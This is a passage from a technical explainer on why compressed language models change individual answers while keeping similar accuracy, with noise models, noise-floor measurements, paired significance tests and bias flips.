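Wrong answers changed more than two and a half times as often as right ones, and half of the wrong answers that changed became right. Both facts are needed to explain the small loss in accuracy. If only 5.0% of wrong answers had changed, and a third of those had become right, the copy would have lost about 2.6 points. If wrong answers had changed at the actual rate but only a third of those had become right, it would have lost about 1.6 points.

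Wrong answers change more often than right ones because the probabilities of the model's top two choices tend to be closer, so a small disturbance can swap them. For Llama-2 70B on MMLU, Dutta and colleagues found an average margin of 0.76 between the first and second choice when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong.

The changed answers are correct so often because the compressed model switches to the original model's second choice, which is usually a better guess than a random option. Suppose the original gives option A 42%, option B 38% and the other two 20% together, and these probabilities match how often each option is right. Over 100 such questions, A is right 42 times and B 38 times. A compressed copy that switches from A to B on all 100 loses 42 right answers, gains 38 and stays wrong on the other 20. Changing every answer therefore lowers accuracy by only four points.

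When Llama-2 70B and its 4-bit copy answered a question differently, the original was right about 40% of the time, the copy about 30%, and both were wrong the remaining 30%.

This explanation doesn't require the copy to have gained any knowledge. Dutta and colleagues supported that reading by adding random noise to the weights of Llama-3 8B without compressing the model. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy went from 53.24% to 53.49%, and 6.05% of the answers flipped. On GSM8K, with less noise, accuracy went from 49.39% to 48.97%, and 8.23% of the answers flipped.

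The flipped questions also tend to be of intermediate difficulty. On the MATH benchmark, where difficulty runs from 1 (easiest) to 5 (hardest), the average was 2.49 for problems that both Llama-3 8B and its 4-bit copy solved, 2.98 for problems that only one of them solved, and 3.56 for problems that neither solved.

Different schemes often change the answers to the same questions. On MMLU, 84.0% of Llama-2 70B's answers stayed the same under all six schemes. If each scheme had changed answers independently at its measured rate, only about 73% would have stayed the same. The average margin was 0.73 on questions where no scheme changed the answer, 0.23 where one scheme did, and 0.06 where four or five did.

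Rounding may also disturb some inputs more than others, which could help explain the overlap, along with small margins. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3-bit and 4-bit methods on samples of web text. The two methods in a pair tended to make large errors on the same samples, with an average correlation of 0.82. The size of the numbers that the original model passes between layers helped predict which samples these would be.

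### Counting the answers that stay right

In the preprint *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the share of questions that both models get right, which they call correctness agreement. This is the quantity r in the first section's table. For two models with the same accuracy α, it can range from 2α − 1 or zero, whichever is larger, up to α. Two models at 60% accuracy can therefore share anywhere from a third to all of their right answers.

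Correctness agreement is hard to interpret without the two accuracies. A value of 60% is perfect if both models are 60% accurate, but means that a fifth of the right answers have changed if both are 75% accurate. With the accuracies it contains the same information as the flip rate:

flip rate = original's accuracy + copy's accuracy − 2 × correctness agreement

For Llama-2 70B and its 4-bit copy, correctness agreement works out at 60.0%. Like the flip rate, it ignores changes between wrong answers.

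Rababah and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters in eight formats, from 8 bits down to 2, of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary hardware. They used three multiple-choice tasks, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC. They report that the quantized copies' behavior usually shifted even where accuracy and perplexity held up.

They also looked for the cause in the weights of the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another. From 8 to 5 bits, the mean, spread and shape of the weights' distribution stayed nearly the same. Below 5 bits they became distorted, especially at 3 and 2 bits. But these statistics can't rule out changed answers at higher precision, because rounding can move every weight and leave the distribution almost unchanged.

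### A noise model of changed answers

The explanation from small margins becomes a formula if compression acts like random noise. Let m be the original's margin between two options and σ the typical size of the disturbance. If the disturbance follows a normal distribution centered on zero, the answer changes when the disturbance is larger than the margin and points the other way:

chance of a change = Φ(−|m| / σ)

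where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For σ = 2, the formula gives these chances:

| Margin | Margin divided by σ | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 2 | 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.1% |

Almost all changes should therefore occur on inputs where the margin is less than twice the noise. The number of changes depends on how many such inputs the test contains.

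Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) tested the formula on reward models in *The Vulnerability Window*, a November preprint. A reward model scores written replies, and developers use the scores to decide which of two replies is better. The margin is the difference between the two scores. The researchers quantized eight reward models to 4 bits in up to four ways and compared their decisions on 2,985 pairs of replies for which the better reply was known.

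Between 1.1% and 12.3% of the decisions changed. The changes were most balanced in a 1-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.2, where 60 decisions went from right to wrong and 59 from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points, while 4.0% of its decisions flipped.

Shewale and colleagues tested the formula by measuring σ, the standard deviation of the change in margin, on half of the pairs and predicting the flip rate on the other half. The table gives four results. NF4 is one of the two 4-bit formats in bitsandbytes, and plain rounding moves each weight to the nearest available value.

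| Reward model and scheme | σ | Predicted flips | Observed flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, NF4 | 1.58 | 11.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, plain rounding | 2.31 | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, NF4 | 1.23 | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, NF4 | 1.00 | 2.1% | 1.2% |

The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 combinations of model and scheme that Shewale and colleagues report. But 89% to 100% of the flips occurred where the margin was below 2σ, as the formula predicted. They don't explain the excess. A few large disturbances may inflate the standard deviation while most are smaller than a normal distribution would suggest, or disturbances may be larger where margins are wide and they can't change the decision.

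If researchers fit σ to the observed changes instead of measuring it separately, the curve can match those changes closely. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) did this for two language models that fill in many positions of a text at once. The fitted curve differed from the observed rates by an average of 0.1 percentage points for one model and 0.8 for the other. Where the margin was below 0.1, 47% and 51% of the choices changed, close to the 50% that noise without a preferred direction would produce. These results are good evidence for the shape of the curve, but they don't show that anyone can predict the number of changes in advance.

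Shewale and colleagues used chat models as judges that chose between reply A and reply B, and the formula failed for some of them. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did. Many decisions changed at margins of three to five times σ, where the formula predicts almost no changes.

Even without the formula, the margin helps identify which decisions change. On reward models, a randomly chosen changed decision has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen unchanged one about 93% of the time. Counting changes on 200 sample problems predicted the rate of change on the remaining problems with an average error of about 1 point, compared with 2.35 points for the formula. The formula did better than the count on a different dataset, because the count cannot adjust to a different mix of margins. A simpler curve fitted to the margins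 did about as well as the formula there, so the advantage comes from using margins rather than from the normal distribution.

Margins also explain why small models are more fragile. With NF4, 24.9% of comparisons had a margin below 2σ in the Qwen3 reward model with 0.6 billion parameters, compared with 7.0% in the one with 8 billion. The larger model's scores for good and bad replies are further apart relative to the disturbance from quantization. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) likewise found that responses changed more often where the original model had given its words lower probabilities.

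Suppose that in the noise model near-ties are spread evenly over small margins, and that each swap lowers accuracy in proportion to the margin, as in the example of options A and B. Doubling σ then doubles both the number of changed answers and the average accuracy lost per change, so the total loss quadruples. As compression gets milder, the accuracy loss therefore shrinks much faster than the flip rate, and a mild scheme can change several percent of answers while barely reducing accuracy.

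The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reward model roughly follows this rule. From the mildest to the harshest of its four quantized versions, the flip rate rose from 3.58% to 6.20%, a factor of 1.7. The accuracy loss rose from 0.97 to 3.32 points, a factor of 3.4, compared with the 3.0 that the rule predicts. Other models fit the rule less well. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, the loss grew from almost nothing to 4.2 points while the flip rate slightly more than doubled. The assumption that the noise has no preferred direction is therefore only approximate, and some schemes do push a particular model towards worse decisions.

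If noise mostly changes a prediction to the model's second-ranked answer, a compressed model should make mistakes that the original was already close to making. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) reports this pattern in quantized models that call software tools. Errors before and after quantization had a correlation of 0.97, and only 0.18% were of a new kind. One model already tended to invent plausible but nonexistent tools, and quantization made it do so more often.

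### What shrinking margins can and cannot explain

Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) propose a different description, in which quantization shrinks margins. As *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reports their proposal, the margin m′ after quantization is roughly a linear function of the margin before:

m′ ≈ c·m + b

The factor c is usually below one, and the fit predicts flip rates for 16 language models.

Shrinkage alone cannot change an answer. If c is 0.8 and b is zero, a margin of 1 becomes 0.8 and a margin of 0.01 becomes 0.008, but the first choice stays ahead in both cases. For the fit to predict any flips, it needs either a negative b, which pushes small margins below zero, or scatter around the line, so that some inputs end up well below their predicted margin. With normal scatter of size s, the chance of a change is

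Φ(−(c·m + b) / s)

Shrinkage then makes a change more likely because it brings the options closer together relative to the scatter. With b = 0, s = 0.5 and a margin of 1, the chance of a change is 2.3% without shrinkage (c = 1) and 5.5% with c = 0.8. The noise model is the special case with c = 1 and b = 0.

*Sirius-Tiamat* fitted the same line to an encoder, a model that reads text and makes its decision in a single pass. It found that rounding the weights caused almost no shrinkage, with c between 0.95 and 1.01. As precision fell from 8 to 3 bits, b fell from −0.02 to −1.23, and the share of the variation explained by the line fell from 100% to 39%. The fit predicted the flip rate on new items to within 1.3 points at every precision. The encoder's answers changed because of a downward shift and growing scatter.

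The margin can shift downward even if rounding does not specifically weaken the first choice. If the margin is measured between the original model's first choice and whichever of several rivals scores highest after rounding, neutral noise will lower it on average, because any of the rivals may happen to rise.

Shewale and colleagues did find that margins shrank in some reward models. Plain rounding reduced the margins of their smallest model by about 41%. But adding c and b to the noise model improved its predictions of flips on new comparisons in only 17 of 30 cases. For plain rounding, the scheme that shrank margins, adding them made the predictions worse in five of eight cases. So margins may shrink in some models and not in others, but small margins and scatter predict changed answers in all of these studies.

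### Changed tokens and total variation

The studies so far mostly count changed answers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026), a single-author preprint from October, counts changed tokens and compares their number with how far the probabilities moved. The tests cover 802 altered copies of 19 models. The alterations include several forms of rounding and pruning, layer removal and random noise in the weights. At each position in a text, the original and the copy are given the same preceding words, and Felicio counts a flip whenever their top-1 predictions for the next token differ, whether or not either token is right.

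Total variation is half the summed absolute difference between two sets of probabilities. If the original gives three tokens 50%, 30% and 20% and the copy gives them 40%, 45% and 15%, the differences are 10, 15 and 5 points and the total variation is 15%. Felicio averaged total variation over all positions and found that the average nearly equals the share of changed tokens. The median ratio of that share to the average was 1.05, and 95% of the copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. A copy with an average total variation of 8% would typically change about 8.4% of the predicted tokens.

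Total variation and the share of changed tokens do not have to match. A copy that lowers the top token's probability from 99% to 89% at every position has a total variation of 10% but changes no tokens. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 51% and 49% at every position, a copy that swaps them has a total variation of only 2% but changes every token. Felicio proves an upper limit on changed tokens for a given total variation, but typical copies reached only 16% of that limit. The close match between the two quantities must therefore come from how compression distributes its changes.

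A simplified case shows why generic noise produces it. Suppose each position has only two candidate tokens, and let g be the gap between their logits. Suppose the gaps are spread evenly, with a share ρ of the positions per unit of g. Compression moves each gap by a small amount d, up or down with equal probability.

- The prediction changes only if the gap is smaller than d and moves downwards. That happens at a share ρd/2 of the positions.
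- The leading token has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), which changes by p(1 − p) for each unit of g. With two tokens, the total variation at a position is therefore p(1 − p)d. Summing p(1 − p) over all gaps from zero upwards gives the total rise in p, from 1/2 to 1, which is 1/2. The average total variation is therefore also ρd/2.

In real text, wide gaps are rarer than they would be if gaps were evenly spread, so each changed token comes with less total variation, which pushes the ratio above one. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability. This adds total variation without necessarily changing the prediction, so it pushes the ratio below one. Both effects are stronger where the model is less certain, and they largely offset each other.

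To test whether noise alone could explain the actual ratios, Felicio calculated how independent normal noise on every logit would change the original models' probabilities. The calculation predicted the ratio for each combination of model and text with a median error of about 3%. Real compression also changed the gap between the top two tokens about as much as random noise in the weights did at the same KL divergence, and lowered it about as often as it raised it. These results fit the noise model from the previous experiments and cover far more kinds of compression.

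KL divergence is harder to convert into a number of changed tokens. For small disturbances, KL grows with the square of the disturbance's size, while the number of changed tokens grows in proportion to that size, so the number of changed tokens grows with the square root of KL. The factor between them also depends on the model and the text, because KL is an average that a few strongly disturbed tokens can dominate. At Felicio's typical values, a KL divergence of 0.03 corresponds to about 8% changed tokens on Wikipedia text but only about 4% on GSM8K solutions. For a single model and text, KL still ranks compressed copies almost perfectly by number of changed tokens, consistent with the 0.98 correlation between KL and flips that Dutta and colleagues found on MMLU. When Felicio compared copies across different models and texts, KL put them in the wrong order in 11% of cases and total variation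 did so in 1%.

Felicio also made some predictions before collecting new data. On program code, the ratio stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight of the original models. For three models from outside the study, the ratio stayed within the earlier range in 37 of 38 copies made with real compression software. On code, however, it fell to a median of 0.91 for one of these three models. The match therefore usually holds, but it has known exceptions and can be off by about a tenth.

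All of these figures describe single tokens after identical preceding text. They do not predict how changes build up when a model writes freely, or how much accuracy falls, which can differ greatly between two pruning methods that change the same share of tokens. Felicio did not test distilled students. The argument holds only if the disturbances resemble noise around the original model's outputs. Distilled students may not meet that condition, because they learn their own weights and, as Nagarajan and colleagues found, depart systematically from their teachers.

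## Telling compression flips from ordinary variation, and what flips cost

A quantized language model can answer differently from the original because of the rounding, or because the two ran on different software. Even an unquantized model sometimes changes its answers when rerun with the same weights and questions and no random sampling. The share of answers that change in this way is the noise floor. A count of changed answers after compression is hard to interpret without knowing the noise floor.

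### Why the same weights can give different answers

A network computes most of its numbers by adding up long lists of products. Computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it gets 100.4, rounds that to 100, and ends at 100 after adding the second 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, and the common BF16 format keeps only two to three significant digits. Kübler and colleagues point out that the rounding errors build up from one step of the computation to the next.

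Several things outside the model affect the order of addition:

- The engine is the software that loads and runs the model. Three common engines, transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp, use different code for the same network.
- The batch is the group of requests that a server processes together. Its size, and the length of the other requests in it, can change how the server splits up the sums.
- A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on the graphics processor. An engine may have several kernels for the same operation.
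- The hardware also matters, including the number of processors that share the work.

The disturbances are usually tiny, so they change an answer mainly where the top two options are nearly tied.

### Measuring the noise floor

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, used the same questions to measure these effects and the effect of quantization. They tested two classifiers from the internet company Cloudflare, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, on the first 200 questions from each of 12 public tasks, 2,400 in total. A classifier might decide, for example, which of 77 types of request a bank customer is making. The table gives the number of flips, which the researchers define as any changed decision, including a change from one wrong answer to another.

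| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, unquantized model | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, unquantized model | 0 | 4 (0.17%) |
| Restart of vLLM, 8-bit copy (FP8) | 5 (0.21%) | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 4-bit copy (NVFP4) | 20 (0.83%) | 22 (0.92%) |
| Engine, from transformers to llama.cpp | 6 (0.25%) | 16 (0.67%) |
| Engine, from transformers to vLLM | 8 (0.33%) | 13 (0.54%) |
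| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 (0.33%) | 15 (0.62%) |
| Kernel for one type of layer | 10 (0.42%) | 14 (0.58%) |
| 8-bit quantization in llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 (0.88%) | 25 (1.04%) |
| 8-bit quantization in vLLM (FP8) | 51 (2.12%) | 39 (1.62%) |
| 4-bit quantization in llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 (5.79%) | 84 (3.50%) |
| 4-bit quantization in vLLM (NVFP4) | 139 (5.79%) | 136 (5.67%) |

Changes unrelated to quantization altered at most 0.92% of decisions, although the underlying scores often changed. When the researchers restarted vLLM with the unquantized 27B model, only 6.7% of questions produced exactly the same scores as before, but just four decisions changed.

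The kernel change is the easiest to make by accident. The version of transformers in these tests chose among three kernels based on which packages were installed, and did not report which one it used. Someone who installs a package for an unrelated purpose could therefore change about one decision in 200.

Before analyzing the quantization results, Blagojevich and Sunderland wrote down five predictions. Two failed because they had underestimated how many decisions 8-bit quantization would change. They expected the FP8 copy to change no more decisions than restarting the unquantized model would, but for the 9B model the copy changed 51 and the restart changed none. They also expected a change of engine to alter at least as many decisions as 8-bit quantization, but the engine change altered 6 or 8, while quantization altered 21 and 51. Both predictions failed again when the researchers later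 applied them to the 27B model.

Every 4-bit copy changed clearly more decisions than any source of variation other than quantization. The 8-bit copies did so in 29 of 32 comparisons, and the three exceptions all involve Q8_0. In the 9B model, Q8_0 changed 21 decisions, which is indistinguishable from the 20 changed by restarting the NVFP4 copy. In the 27B model, it changed 25, which is not clearly more than the 22 changed by restarting the NVFP4 copy or the 16 changed by moving to llama.cpp.

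These exceptions concern the size of the effect rather than its cause. llama.cpp reproduced every result exactly after a restart, so the switch to the 8-bit Q8_0 format must have caused the changes seen there. But anyone willing to move the 27B model to another engine without retesting it has little reason to retest it after a switch to Q8_0.

Subtracting the floor from a count of changed decisions would be a mistake. The researchers started the 27B model's NVFP4 copy three times and compared each run with the unquantized model in transformers. The runs differed from it on 137, 139 and 137 decisions. The first two runs disagreed with each other on 22, so at least 127 of the changes in each were on the same questions. Restarting the copy replaced less than a tenth of the changed decisions with others and left the total nearly the same.

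Measuring the floor also takes more than one restart. The second and third runs differed on only 4 decisions, but each differed from the first on 22. The first run had compiled its code from scratch and processed more questions than the other two, and the researchers could not tell which of these mattered.

These floors come from one type of machine and two related models, and they can be higher under other conditions. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite work by Li and colleagues in which raising the number of simultaneous users from one to 64 changed up to 3.2% of decisions in vLLM, more than any 8-bit copy changed here.

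Kübler and colleagues also found a higher rate of flips from ordinary variation when they tested Llama-3.1 8B on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions, counting only flips between right and wrong. Running the same command a second time flipped 1.3% of the scores, and changing the engine, the number of processors or the hardware flipped 2.4% to 2.8%. Some of these benchmarks require written solutions, where flips are more common.

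A high floor makes some earlier flip rates harder to interpret. Dutta and colleagues ran their SmoothQuant copies in the TensorRT engine and all their other quantized copies in transformers. The change of engine is unlikely to account for the 13.6% of answers that flipped in Llama-2 7B, but it could account for a noticeable part of the 3.7% in the 70B model.

### Gains and losses over 31,275 questions

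Flips can cancel in an accuracy score, as in a recent test on Blagojevich and Sunderland's full set of 31,275 questions. The 27B model's Q4_K_M copy got six fewer questions right than the original, a drop of 0.02 percentage points. Yet 1,000 of its answers differed, of which 436 went from right to wrong, 430 from wrong to right, and 134 from one wrong answer to another.

| Copy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to a different wrong answer | Net change in right answers |
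|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, Q8_0 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9B, FP8 | 193 | 129 | 52 | −64 |
| 9B, Q4_K_M | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
| 9B, NVFP4 | 769 | 472 | 185 | −297 |
| 27B, Q8_0 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 27B, FP8 | 241 | 208 | 71 | −33 |
| 27B, Q4_K_M | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 27B, NVFP4 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

Blagojevich and Sunderland label this split exploratory because they had not committed to it in advance. The label matters less for a simple count like this than for a pattern researchers found by searching many possible ones, where it is a serious warning.

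A bigger problem is that the comparison also includes a change of engine. The original ran in transformers and the Q4_K_M copy in llama.cpp. Moving the unquantized 27B model between the two engines changed 156 decisions on the same questions. The effects of the engine change and quantization can add up on some questions and cancel on others, so we can't tell exactly how many of the 436 losses came from quantization.

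### A paired test for real losses

If a copy scores slightly lower than the original, it may really be worse, or it may by chance have lost more correct answers than it gained on these particular questions. The usual way to compare two percentages assumes separate samples. It overstates the uncertainty here because both models answered the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

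A paired test, such as the one the statistician Quinn McNemar described in 1947, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the copy is as accurate as the original in general, each flip is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test counts the losses among the flips and calculates how likely at least that many losses would be in that case.

Suppose an original network answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and two copies each answer 585 correctly. Both copies have lost 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, but they have different numbers of flips.

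| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 25 | 115 |
| Wrong to right | 10 | 100 |
| Flip rate | 3.5% | 21.5% |
| Chance of at least this many losses if equally accurate | 0.8% | 17% |

Copy A has probably become less accurate. A fair coin would give 25 or more heads in 35 tosses less than once in a hundred attempts. Copy B's losses and gains are close enough that its drop could easily be chance, even though six times as many of its scores changed. For a given drop in accuracy, more flips make it harder to show that the drop is real.

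For two equally accurate models tested on n questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

√(flip rate / n)

which is 0.6 points for copy A and 1.5 for copy B. If each model had answered its own separate set of questions, it would be 2.2 points for both, and neither drop would stand out.

Kübler and colleagues presented a one-sided version of this test at ICLR 2026 and claim that it lets evaluators confidently attribute accuracy drops of 0.3% to real degradation. Their example is a version of Llama-3.3 70B that keeps the original weights but stores and processes the model's memory of the preceding text in 8 bits. On 20,282 questions, its accuracy fell from 57.15% to 56.87%. The paired standard error was 0.14 points, whereas treating the two scores as independent would have given about 0.49 points, more than the drop.

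The evidence for this drop is weaker than the claim suggests. The researchers combined the benchmarks in three ways. If accuracy had not really changed, the probability of such a result would be 2.5% when pooling all the questions, 4.6% when looking for the largest drop on any one benchmark, and 7.6% when combining the separate results of all the benchmarks. They count a model as degraded if any of the three probabilities is below 5%, a rule that could wrongly flag up to 15% of harmless changes. The evidence for larger drops is much stronger. The same 8-bit treatment lowered Llama-3.1 8B's score by 0.79 points, and losses would outnumber gains by that much only about twice in 100,000 cases if the treatment had no real effect on accuracy.

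The same test applies to Blagojevich and Sunderland's counts. For the 9B model's FP8 copy, 193 of 322 flips were losses. A fair coin would give at least that many about once in 4,500 attempts, so the copy's loss of 0.20 points is very unlikely to be chance. For the 27B model's Q4_K_M copy, 436 of 866 flips were losses, and a fair coin would give at least that many 43% of the time.

That second result does not show that the copy behaves like the original. The test only checks whether losses outnumber gains, so a copy can pass it after changing any number of answers, as long as losses and gains are equal. The Q4_K_M copy changed 1,000 decisions. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, an FP8 copy of Llama-3.1 8B scored 0.04 points higher than the original, but 8.7% of its scores flipped, more than six times as many as when they reran the original. A test on few questions can also miss a real loss,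 so a non-significant result does not show that accuracy stayed the same.

Kübler and colleagues prefer the paired test to flip counts for finding degraded models, because flips also occur without compression, which leaves no natural value to test a flip count against. They are right about accuracy. But a developer who needs the same answers as before can compare the compressed model's flip rate with the rate from repeated runs of the original, as Blagojevich and Sunderland did. A drop-in replacement has to do well on both, since the paired test checks for lost accuracy and the flip-rate comparison checks for changed answers.

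### Flips and the quality of written replies

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips on multiple-choice questions are a sign of worse performance on other tasks. They tested this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part tasks that require written replies, and had GPT-4 score the replies out of ten.

| Scheme | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit original) | 6.52 | 7.43 | 7.39 |
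| GPTQ, 8-bit | 6.52 | 7.23 | 7.34 |
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | 6.54 | 7.06 | 7.22 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 6.86 | 7.00 | not tested |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6.46 | 6.80 | 7.16 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 6.44 | 6.94 | 7.05 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 6.81 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

All the quantized copies of the two larger models scored lower on MT-Bench than their originals. The losses were bigger in the second part of each task, which builds on the first, and reached 10% for Llama-2 70B. Among the larger models, copies with more MMLU flips tended to score lower on MT-Bench.

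Two of the 13-billion-parameter copies scored about 0.3 points higher than their original, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's scoring. The same noise can also lower a score, and some of the 70-billion-parameter model's losses are no larger than those gains. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of the 70-billion-parameter model flipped only 0.26% of the MMLU answers, yet it scored 0.2 points lower on MT-Bench. The original may have happened to receive a score that was too high, which would make every copy look worse. If we use the 8-bit GPTQ copy as the baseline, the other five copies are still worse, but their average loss shrinks from 0.47 points to 0.26.

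The researchers also read replies from Llama-2 70B and two copies compressed with bitsandbytes. One task asked what happens to a satellite's orbit when its speed decreases. They judged the original model's answer correct and both copies' answers wrong, and both copies justified their answers with incorrect physics. The 4-bit copy also ignored instructions, for instance by leaving out a story's required opening sentence.

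Dutta and colleagues summarize ten of the roughly 30 tasks in which they found similar problems. Examples chosen for their problems show what can go wrong, but not how often a copy gave a better reply than the original. The researchers call this assessment subjective and say that flips may or may not lead to visibly worse results in a given use. The MT-Bench results are reasonable evidence that quantization made the larger models somewhat worse at written replies, but not that each flip on a multiple-choice test corresponds to a fixed amount of damage.

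### Changes in biased responses

An unchanged average can also be misleading when the changes affect particular people. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) quantized ten models in five ways each and compared the 50 copies with their originals on 13 tests of social bias. They call a change between a biased and an unbiased response a "bias flip".

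Even when the overall bias score did not change significantly, up to 21% of responses switched. The highest rate was on FMT10K, which gives a model misleading claims over a five-turn conversation and examines its last reply. The rate was 13% to 14% on BBQ and an implicit-association test, which both have fixed answer options. When overall scores did change significantly, they were about as likely to improve as to worsen.

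The figure for FMT10K depends on another language model, which classified each reply as harmful or not. Hua and colleagues found that this judge overcounted changes on some of the tests with written replies, and they treat the rates on those tests as upper limits. The results with fixed options do not depend on the judge. Some switches in long replies would presumably also occur if an unquantized model were rerun, as the noise-floor experiments suggest.

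In the BBQ questions that the researchers used, a short text mentions two people and the question asks which of them did something. The text does not contain the answer, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. The models gave that option almost no probability and often split the rest nearly evenly between the two people, so many of the changes on BBQ probably replaced one unfounded guess with another. On SocialStigmaQA, where the models gave almost all the probability to the option that the question can't be answered, fewer than 1% of the responses changed.

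The effects can differ between groups. Across all models, quantization changed the share of biased BBQ responses by −1.1 points for short people and +1.6 points for men. For the quantized copies of Qwen 2.5 14B, the figures were −10.3 and +7 points. The extremes for single copies were −14.1 and +18.6 points. The paper's introduction attributes both extremes to one model, but its results attribute them to Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. With so many copies and groups, chance alone would produce some large values, so the extremes are a poor guide to the typical effect.

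A copy that treats short people better and men worse by the same amount is no more biased overall than the original. But its developer can no longer rely on tests of the original to know which groups the copy treats badly or which prompts produce a biased reply. A careful developer has to repeat those tests, even if the changes are neutral on average. According to Hua and colleagues, choosing a larger model does not reliably avoid the problem, but using 8 bits instead of 4 helps a lot. Simple 8-bit rounding significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods.

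### Equal numbers of changes, unequal losses

Two compressed copies can differ from the original about equally often but perform very differently. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on the GSM8K mathematics problems. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. Wanda also accounts for the usual size of each weight's inputs. Both copies had a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original and changed nearly the same share of tokens, which would be about 7% at the study's typical rates. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8.

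Nobody has explained this difference, but some tokens in a solution matter more than others. Replacing a 6 with an 8 usually makes the answer wrong, while replacing "so" with "therefore" doesn't change it. The token counts also don't show how well each copy recovers from its own mistakes when it writes a solution itself, and one copy may recover more often than the other. The gain of 4.8 points may be partly luck, but the gap of 38 points between the two copies is too large for luck to explain.

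This is one model on one benchmark, but it rules out a fixed ratio between changed tokens and lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues found a milder example with flipped scores instead of changed tokens. In Llama-3.1 8B, the FP8 copy flipped 8.7% of the scores and lost no accuracy, while the version with the 8-bit memory flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points.

The correlation between flips and MT-Bench scores is consistent with this, because Dutta and colleagues compared quantization schemes, and coarser rounding generally produces both more flips and worse replies. Among copies made in similar ways, the one with more flips is therefore likely to be worse. But two methods that disturb a network differently, such as magnitude pruning and Wanda, can produce the same number of flips and different amounts of damage, so a developer has to measure performance on the intended task.

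## What an agreement score shows about an interpretable stand-in

Suppose a bank decides on loan applications with a neural network, and a researcher wants to know how the network decides. She trains a short list of rules to reproduce its decisions, finds that the rules give the same answer for 97% of applicants, and presents the rules as an explanation of the network. She could mean any of three things by that:

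- **Same answers on average.** The rules and the network rarely disagree on applicants like the ones she tested.
- **Same answer on this input.** The two agree on the particular applicant, or kind of applicant, whose decision she wants to explain.
- **Same internal reason.** The rules reach their answer from the same facts as the network, and by corresponding steps.

The 97% score is direct evidence only that the two models usually give the same answer. To check a particular applicant, she has to run both models on that application. To compare the models' reasons, she has to change an input and see how each one responds. Suppose the network refuses people with low incomes, while the rules refuse people from certain postcodes where most residents have low incomes. The two agree on nearly everyone, but if she raises only the income on a refused application, the network approves the loan and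 the rules still refuse it.

Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that a distilled student can match its teacher on the few quantities measured in training and testing and still differ on others. Wang cites, as one example, a test of distilled code models that found behavioral discrepancies of up to 62% that did not show up in accuracy scores.

### How much disagreement an average can hide

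Let d be the share of all inputs on which the stand-in and the network disagree, and take any set that makes up a share p of the inputs. At worst, every disagreement falls inside that set. The disagreements in the set then make up d of all inputs, so

highest possible disagreement within the set = d / p, or 100% if p is smaller than d

For 97% agreement, d is 3%:

| Size of the set, as a share of all inputs | Highest possible disagreement within it |
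|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 3% or less | 100% |

If 3% of the bank's applicants are recent immigrants, the rules could mispredict the network's decision for every one of them and still have an agreement score of 97%.

A perfect test score also does not rule out disagreement, because a test covers only a sample of inputs. If the true rate of disagreement is q, the chance of seeing none in n random tests is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. After n tests without a disagreement, we can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 tests, that is 0.3%, so the two models could still disagree on every input in a set that makes up 0.3% of all inputs.

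If 1,000 random tests find no disagreement, the stand-in and the original model could still disagree on up to about 30% of a set that makes up 1% of the inputs, because only about ten of the tests will have come from that set. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 30,000 random tests, but only 300 if the researcher draws them all from the set.

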